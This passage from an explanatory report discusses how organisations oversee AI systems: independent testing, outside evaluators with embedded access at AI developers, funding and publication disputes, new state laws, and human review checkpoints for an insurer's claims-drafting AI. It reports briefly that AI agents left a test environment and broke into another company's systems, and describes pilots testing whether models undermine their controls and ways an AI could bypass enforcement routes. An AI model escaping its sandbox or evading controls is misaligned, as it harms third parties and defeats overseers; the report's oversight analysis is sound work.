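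The company's volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The number of changes per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the company coped mainly by moving review to software.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
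| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may have read it carefully but, judging by the numbers, peers under pressure can become as undemanding as the boards the FCA criticised. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They can't rule out a slower decline, because their measures miss incidents, code that is hard to maintain, and defects that nobody reversed. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

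Wider data on review are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared with results weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

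### Arrangements in between

An organisation can move some testing away from the builders without setting up a separate department. *5.1.1 Independent Testing*, from a syllabus for software testers, lists several degrees of independence, beginning with developers who test their colleagues' work. It also recommends testing at several levels, with independent testers at some of them and developers at the lower ones. Three arrangements of this kind would suit the insurer.

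| Form | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer from another product team | Mostly kept, unless the teams share tools or sample claims | Partial, because both teams answer to the head of technology | None, because the head of technology pays for both |
| A central testing team that runs the test software while builders write most of the cases | Partial, because the builders choose what to test | Kept only if the team reports outside technology | Kept only if its budget comes from outside technology |
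| A validator who sits with the builders but works for the risk department | Kept at first, but likely to weaken | Kept | Kept |

The reviewer from another product team is the cheapest of the three. She did not write the drafter, so she may question the rule about the excess, but she has the same launch targets as the people whose work she reviews and may soon want a favour from them. Using a central testing team resembles the arrangement Anthropic found most effective for its own tests, in which dedicated teams own the core software while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks.

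Seating a validator with the builders addresses many of the objections to separate teams, because she sees each day's edits and hears which kinds of claim the builders are worried about. Her reporting line also matters. CMCrossroads' *Independent Testers?* describes the worry that a tester who reports to the programmers' manager is more easily persuaded when a programmer calls a change "minor". The writer favours shared teams and disagrees with people who use this worry as an argument for separating testers. Having the validator report to the risk department deals with the worry while letting her stay with the builders.

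After some months of sitting next to the builders, a validator will probably have adopted their view of what a normal claim looks like. The risk department can limit this by taking her test claims from its own files and moving her to a different team every year.

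## The case for outside evaluators

A validator who works alongside the builders but reports to the risk department is still the insurer's employee, and so is the chief risk officer. Their separate reporting line does little to protect their independence when the chief executive, who is above both the risk and technology departments, wants the system launched. Supporters of outside evaluators conclude that no employee is independent enough to judge a system the company badly wants to use.

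An organisation that buys its AI has a further reason to use outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides the information an evaluation needs into two parts. "Upstream" information covers how the developer built the model: its training data, test records, version history and safeguards. "Downstream" information, such as logs, complaints and the way staff handle outputs, comes from the system in use. Deployers rarely see any upstream information, and many don't collect the downstream information available to them.

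The insurer's validators can run 300 claims through the drafter and count the errors, but they can't find out what the vendor changed in last month's update or whether it trained its model on those same claims, which would make the error count too low. The vendor won't open its records to twenty insurers, some of which may be building rival systems. It might open them to one evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and a deployer may have no other way to learn how the system was built.

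Kalkar and colleagues call a licensed, expert body that does this work an independent verification organisation (IVO). Its report on the vendor's model would not replace the insurer's own tests. They argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions the evaluator examined, and not automatically to another workflow or set of customers.

### What an outside evaluation needs

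The evaluator and the company first have to agree on what is being tested. Kalkar and colleagues define it as a particular AI service or decision process, never a brand or a family of models. The record should state the version, the permitted and excluded uses, the data and tools connected to the system, who makes the final decision, and what the evaluator left out. OpenAI adds that the software surrounding a model can change its performance, so a report should specify which claim the test was designed to support. The insurer would learn almost nothing from "the vendor's model passed," but it could rely on a finding about the March version drafting motor decisions from the current policy wordings, with a claims expert reading every refusal.

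The evaluator then writes and records a plan before testing begins. The plan sets out the question, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator may change the plan later if they document and justify the changes, and the report separates the planned tests from further exploration. Without this record, an evaluator who found errors in 8 per cent of storm claims could decide, after a call from the vendor, that storm claims were never in scope.

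For an outside evaluator, access means documents, logs, people and the model itself. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are useful because they can reveal what nobody chose to write down. An evaluator who sees only what the developer selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from Smith, McKenzie and Jones.

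Some requests will go too far, and developers have secrets worth protecting. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company propose an alternative and have a neutral arbitrator make the final decision. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result. Otherwise, a vendor that withholds its error logs would get a better result than one that hands over embarrassing logs.

The evaluator also has to control the method and be free to publish. Kalkar and colleagues suggest publishing in layers. The company under assessment and an oversight body would get the full report, a deployer would get the parts about its own system, and the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limits. The company could fix faults and dispute findings, and the evaluator would then retest, but the company could not suppress an important finding.

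### Who pays

In the most common arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

Shopping around does harm even if every evaluator is strict. Suppose the vendor's drafter has a serious fault that each evaluation has a 70 per cent chance of finding. The drafter has a 30 per cent chance of passing a single evaluation. If the vendor can hire up to three evaluators and show its customers only a pass, its chance of getting a pass rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This assumes that the evaluators miss faults independently, and the vendor gains less by trying again the more their misses overlap. A public register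 of every evaluation begun would let the insurer see the failures as well as the pass.

An evaluator can avoid taking the developer's money by raising donations. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept access and tokens (units of model use) from the companies it assesses. Donations also seem unlikely to fund evaluations of ordinary deployers' systems. METR's donors want to know whether the most powerful models are dangerous, and few of them would pay to check an insurer's system for errors such as deducting the excess twice.

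Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled fund. The law would require companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators would collect the fees and choose the evaluator for each job. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Developers of the largest models would pay first, and deployers would join as the market grew.

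The precedents support only parts of this plan. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 for reviewing the results of trials the companies ran. The closest match is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm and make the firm pay. A voluntary pool would be easier to start but also to abandon. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, yet the board still depends on Meta for further money.

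An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if it does other business with the company it evaluates. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars US auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because those services could be worth more than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar an IVO from selling advice or repairs to a company it evaluates.

### The dispute over publication

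Events in the autumn of 2026 tested most of these conditions. In July, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

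In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources. They reportedly feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

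Redactions can weaken an outside evaluation because the facts a company most wants to keep secret may be the ones that show how risky its model is. METR tries to limit the damage by describing what it had to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, states that, except where noted in the text, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. In a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had the unredacted original and judged the company's redactions by published criteria, including whether it agreed with the reasons for them. Readers then need to trust only METR, rather than both METR and the developer.

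An evaluator that depends on developers' invitations has to consider whether it will be invited back, even if it takes no money, and may also soften a report without being told to. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reports that the planned two days became six, spread over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

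### Anthropic's three tiers

By mid-October Anthropic had settled terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that the company is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
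- The third adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

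These terms meet most of the conditions for access and publication, but six researchers may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Krell pointed out that big banks get whole teams of examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades. The comparison is also weak because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

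Accenture, the consulting firm, is a harder case. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, with the details of access and reporting still to be agreed. The planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding would be bad for a product that its parent company helps to sell. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Under a rule like the one for US auditors, Accenture might have to choose between evaluating Claude and helping to sell it.

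### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation.

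The terms are tighter than those METR has at Anthropic. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for Apollo, mainly on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
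| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Those OpenAI has authorised | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | Own conclusions, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

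Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that kind of access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a model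 might well keep it to herself as a result. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has also accepted some real constraints. Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. The two sides may extend the pilots in 2027, and Transluce already intends to do a longer assessment with broader access. However, the November terms fall well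 short of what Altman promised in September.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The company's ostensible reason, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

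These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI's is about the handling of information and Balesni's is about the evaluators' terms. Even if OpenAI was right, thezvi suggests, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly. Evaluators can't learn much from interviews with people who are afraid of losing their jobs. The evaluators' minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October, include protection from retaliation.

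### What the new laws require

When evaluation is voluntary, a company can set the terms or withdraw. Several US states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026, but few of these laws require anyone to undergo it. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the laws and Reuters' account of the White House accord.

| Measure | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations that want official status as an IVO | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods; no duty on developers or deployers to use an IVO |
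| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors | Registration with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Companies that volunteer an AI system | Assessment against the state's standards, in a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large developers of the most advanced models | A yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028, by competent and financially independent auditors |
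| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | The AI companies that signed it | Independent evaluation as one of four voluntary measures, with no method specified |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an evaluation. California regulates evaluators but lets companies decide whether to hire one. Connecticut encourages evaluation by letting a company whose system passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That could help an insurer sued by customers it wrongly refused, but it also gives the insurer a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

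Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page accord, as did President Trump, who has called it "morally binding". OpenAI presents its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because no method is specified, any kind of evaluation would seem to qualify.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, is stricter. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. It too concerns catastrophic risks.

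### What deployers would get from it

Kalkar and colleagues object that this regime is being built around the developers of the largest models. A draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An insurer that underpays a few hundred storm claims by £250 each would cause far less damage than that. In a survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index*, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, and most of the harm those organisations could do is of this ordinary kind.

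The insurer could learn from an Illinois audit that its vendor's model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but not whether the drafter reads its policies correctly. Kalkar and colleagues fear that investment on these terms will produce evaluators who are very good at answering developers' questions but poorly equipped to answer anyone else's. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a wider market for evaluation, but their reading of the laws is fair. Connecticut's pilot is the only measure in the table that is mainly about systems in use.

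They want outside evaluations for only some uses of AI. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may warrant one. They cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. The insurer's risk department can test the drafting tool on past claims without outside help. It needs an outsider mostly to evaluate the vendor's side of the system.

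Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency shows what can happen when a deployer depends on its vendor for information. In this case, which Kalkar and colleagues take from Escher, Banovic and Green, the agency ran an algorithmic system and relied on developers from an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to handle requests for data. When the state's Office of the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits. The auditors were outsiders with a public mandate, which most evaluators of AI lack, but they still depended on the agency for data.

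Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share upstream information with anyone officially evaluating a deployed system. They point to the EU's AI Act, which already makes providers of general-purpose models give some information to the companies that build on them. Until such a duty exists elsewhere, a deployer has to get the same rights by contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. The insurer could require the vendor to keep logs and version records, hand them to an evaluator within ten working days, and make its engineers available for questions. If the vendor refuses, the insurer will know before the purchase that it won't be able to investigate a fault.

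### Computers, tests and a small profession

An evaluator with full publication rights can still depend on others for computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure (computing, data, funding and access to the model). It covers twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa and the role of each of ten government AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most.

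In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The exercise shows that an institute can be a credited co-author without having the means to check the result, though Adan and colleagues caution that this does not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the evaluation alone.

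Conversely, an evaluator sometimes runs tests that somebody else designed. For example, an outside firm that relied on the digital team's answer key would miss the double excess even if it owned every computer involved.

Adan and colleagues count a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but count free computing as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw it. By that standard, METR controls its grant money but only partly controls its free tokens. Transluce, whose computing OpenAI pays for, would count as partly dependent. The insurer could avoid this weakness by paying for the evaluator's model access and adding a contract term that bars the vendor from cutting off that access during the evaluation.

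The evaluators and the developers also know each other. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. They quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on the "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator might hide a fault, but the greater danger is that she never looks for it because everyone she knows worries about something else. For example, before *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on the paper's main subject, models that work against their controls.

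Evaluators who work closely with a developer can still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any outside evaluator. This is only one case, and METR is unusually well funded, but it is evidence that evaluators don't always lose access after an unfavourable report.

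Some remedies would make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would tie up scarce evaluators and make it harder for the same team to compare developers. Kalkar and colleagues would rather enlarge the pool through training and certification, and would add people who know the setting in which a system is used. For a claims drafter, those people are not scarce. A retired claims handler from another insurer, working with a competent tester, would know to ask what happens when one storm damages both a roof and a fence. She is also unlikely to have personal ties to the vendor.

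## The case for expert checkpoints inside the workflow

A retired claims handler who tests the drafter in March won't read the letters it writes in November. Supporters of expert checkpoints also want thorough validation before release, but they expect it to miss some wrong decisions and want people to catch them. Many organisations already rely on people in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74 per cent of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

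### What a test before release misses

Validators can only test on the kinds of claim they know about. Suppose fires caused by e-bike batteries were almost unknown when the insurer's validators drew their sample, and customers now report 100 a month. If the drafter gets 30 per cent of them wrong, it can produce 90 wrong letters before the next quarterly test. An expert reading the first few could notice the errors within days. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of drift among the risks that human oversight is meant to reduce.

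Some faults are too rare to appear reliably in a sample. If one claim in 2,000 comes from a customer who was in hospital when the thirty-day reporting limit expired, the insurer receives about five such claims a month. A random sample of 300 claims has an 86 per cent chance of containing none of them.

Other errors do harm that the insurer can't undo. If it wrongly refuses a claim for a leaking roof, it can pay months later, but by then the family may have spent the winter in a damp house. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how much a system may do alone. His subject is software security, but the reasoning also applies to insurance claims. Where an action is easy to undo, he would often let the system act within limits that an accountable person has set beforehand, and audit a sample later. Where a mistake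 would be severe or hard to reverse, a person should approve each action, provided there is time for an informed review.

A checkpoint does not make a weak system safe. *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), scores a system's risk before giving credit for any human review. The score starts from how much the system can do on its own, and multipliers raise it if the output is hard to reverse, hard to understand or likely to affect patients. An assistant that compares designs for clinical trials scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 30.4, which is "very high", even though people approve the final design. Without this rule, a company could lower a system's risk score by adding a reviewer who never rejects anything. The multipliers are illustrative, however, and a milder set moves three of the framework's four examples down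 a category.

### Where the software holds the draft

The drafter reads the claim file, looks up the policy, reaches a decision and writes a letter. The insurer puts its checkpoint after the letter is written and before anything leaves the company. The software holds both the letter and the payment, and records no decision on the file, until an expert has acted.

Burugupalli and colleagues at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA warn that an approval step placed too early gives little control over what the system does next. A reviewer at a late step may be unable to see an earlier omission. For example, when a customer reports one storm on two forms, the drafter writes two letters. Each looks correct by itself, and two different experts could approve them. The software therefore has to group all of a customer's recent claims before showing any to an expert.

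A long process may need several checkpoints. One of AstraZeneca's systems, which analyses data on diseases and their treatment, stops for approval of the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. For a house fire, the insurer could ask an expert to confirm the cause before the drafter calculates a payment that depends on it.

### Which drafts go to a person

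The insurer's three experts for this work can't carefully read 10,000 drafts a month, so its software selects drafts for them to review by stakes, novelty and confidence, and adds a random sample of the rest. The table counts each draft under the first rule that applies to it.

| Reason for holding the draft | Drafts a month | Wrong drafts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: a refusal, a payment above £10,000 or a customer known to be vulnerable | 1,500 | 150 |
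| Novelty: few similar past claims, or a policy wording that changed in the last three months | 400 | 80 |
| Low confidence: the drafter gives different answers when the software runs it three times | 300 | 65 |
| Random sample of the remainder | 200 | 5 |
| Not held | 7,600 | 200 |

Confidence alone is a poor signal, because the drafter deducts the excess twice every time without showing any uncertainty. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets separate thresholds for confidence, risk and the authority behind an answer, and lets a system act alone only if it passes all three. Under that rule, a high-confidence draft that quotes last year's policy wording would go to a person.

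The random sample shows errors that the other rules miss. Five errors in 200 drafts suggest an error rate of about 2.5 per cent among the letters that nobody checks. If that rate climbs, the insurer's rules are holding the wrong drafts for review.

*READY or Not* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of a system and its reviewers together. If *h* is the share of cases that go to a person, *a* the share of the remaining cases that are right, and *e* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

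reliability = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *e*.

The insurer holds 24 per cent of its drafts for expert review, and 97.4 per cent of the others are correct. If the experts correct 70 per cent of the 300 wrong drafts they receive and spoil no correct ones, 96.3 per cent of the reviewed drafts end up right. Overall, 97.1 per cent of drafts would then be correct, compared with 95 per cent without a checkpoint.

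The reviewed drafts are still slightly less reliable than the unreviewed ones, because the rules send the difficult cases to the experts. *READY or Not* warns that reviewers' success rate can therefore change whenever the organisation moves a threshold. The insurer can't assume that its experts will still correct 70 per cent if it sends them a different mix of cases.

A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two systems in the READY work differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. At 10,000 drafts a month, that would be a difference of 960 reviews. The system that needed less review probably had a signal that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

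### What the expert sees and can do

The expert first reviews the claim forms, photographs, policy wording and the customer's other recent claims. She records whether she would pay, and how much, before the software shows her the drafter's decision and highlights any difference. If she would deduct one excess and the drafter has deducted two, she has a £250 difference to explain.

Ghanem recommends this order because a reviewer who has read the AI's answer no longer makes an independent judgement. He cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. Deciding first takes longer, so the insurer allows an average of ten minutes per draft instead of the six it takes to read one. The insurer could save time by hiding the answer only for refusals and large payments.

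The time allowed for review should be based on measurements of how long a competent handler needs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, which supports selecting cases before they reach the reviewer.

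An expert must be able to approve, change or reject a draft without asking a manager. Rejecting should be as easy as approving, because a tired reviewer will avoid it if it means filling in a twelve-field form. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for AI agents in which the software repeats its checks on any action that a reviewer has modified. The insurer does the same with edited letters, since an expert can mistype a payment. It also lets any expert suspend a type of claim for a day if she sees the same fault several times.

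The insurer requires a second signature on refusals that accuse a customer of fraud. The second expert works from the file without knowing what the first decided, because otherwise each may rely on the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither overseer would take responsibility.

### When the queue is full

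At ten minutes each, 2,400 drafts take 400 hours a month, and three experts have 480 hours between them. That seems comfortable, but waiting times rise steeply as a team approaches its capacity. Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*),

where *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of drafts each can finish in an hour, *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour, and *P* is the chance that a new draft has to wait. It assumes that drafts arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. With three experts who each finish six an hour and 15 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 14 minutes. With 17 arrivals, it is 54 minutes. At 18 or more, the queue grows without limit.

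A checkpoint that adds an hour's wait would be useless in the chat window, but the wait hardly affects a letter. Storms are the greater problem for letters. If a storm brings 24 drafts an hour for five working days, the experts end the week with 240 unread drafts, or 40 hours of work.

Besanson would have the software block any action that no reviewer can consider in time. In his example, a company's purchasing agent must wait for a manager's approval of any order of €50,000 or more, and if 600 seconds pass without an answer, the order does not go ahead. He argues that letting actions through when reviewers are busy would turn the checkpoint off just when it is under load. For the insurer, the safe default is to leave the letter unsent. If the software instead refused every claim that was not reviewed in time, customers would be turned down because the insurer had too few staff.

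*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends the opposite, raising the bar for sending cases to people as the backlog grows. It argues that a fixed rule, such as reviewing everything below 90 per cent confidence, causes long queues and delays critical decisions. Raising the bar makes sense where waiting does more harm than a mistake. At the insurer, however, it would release the most unread drafts during a storm, and the drafter makes its worst errors on storm claims.

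Refusing to adjust the rules for busy periods also has a drawback, because reviewers may make up their own. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers become more selective about what they check as the queue lengthens, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes an explicit cap on review time, so that reviewers never have more work in a period than they can do properly. Submissions above the normal allowance face an extra cost before they join the queue. The cap protects the quality of review, but the backlog can still grow.

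Once the backlog exceeds one day's work, the insurer's claims department lends the checkpoint two extra experienced handlers, and the software stops holding low-confidence drafts that would pay less than £500. An expert still reviews every refusal before it goes out, and a customer still waiting after two days gets a message explaining the delay.

### Checkpoints that staff can skip

Some checkpoints only advise expert review. For example, the software may show a banner recommending that an expert review a letter, but still let staff send it without that review. Staff may follow the advice in a quiet week, but they can ignore it in a busy one, and nobody will know how often they did. With an enforced checkpoint, the software won't send the letter until an expert has approved it.

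Besanson ranks four places to put such a rule, from weakest to strongest.

| Where the rule sits | At the insurer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A sentence telling the drafter to wait for approval before sending a refusal | The model may not follow it |
| The workflow software | Code that sends refusals to the experts' queue | The drafter may reach the mailing system by another route |
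| The tool | A mailing system that rejects any letter without an approval for that exact text | Another tool may also be able to contact customers |
| Outside the AI system | Company access controls that let only the mailing system contact customers | Someone with authority would have to change the controls |

Besanson tested his design on a simulated purchasing task, repeated 50 times. No action broke a strict rule when the software could apply the rule exactly. In further tests, violations corresponded to errors in the enforcement software. Besanson designed the simulation himself, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how it would perform in a company. The results suggest that the insurer's checkpoint could fail if the software misclassifies a refusal as a part payment, because it may then never hold the letter.

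The validators can check whether unapproved refusals get out by trying to send one through every route they know, and by comparing the letters sent with the approvals on record. In an emergency, a named manager can release a letter without review, and the system logs each release. Enforcement guarantees only that someone clicked "approve", so the insurer needs another test to find out whether they read the draft.

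### Testing the checkpoint with known faults

Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs validation like any other, because workload, missing information, automation bias and badly placed approval steps can all weaken it. They call oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. Only five of the 113 sources they reviewed dealt with approval steps and limits on autonomy. Their framework is still unproven, and they plan to try it on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months.

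Validators can test a checkpoint directly by inserting cases with known faults. The insurer's validators take old claims with settled answers and give each draft one error, such as a double excess, an outdated clause or a missed exception for a hospital stay. They mix 50 of these into a month's queue, along with 50 correct drafts to measure false overturns. The experts know that tests happen, but not which drafts are tests. The mailing system blocks all 100, so no customer receives a test letter.

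If the experts catch 35 of the 50 inserted faults, their catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. They may therefore be letting through between 57 and 132 of the 300 wrong drafts that reach them each month. With 200 inserted faults and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 76 per cent. The test is too small to rank the experts, since one who caught 12 of 17 would have an interval of 47 to 87 per cent.

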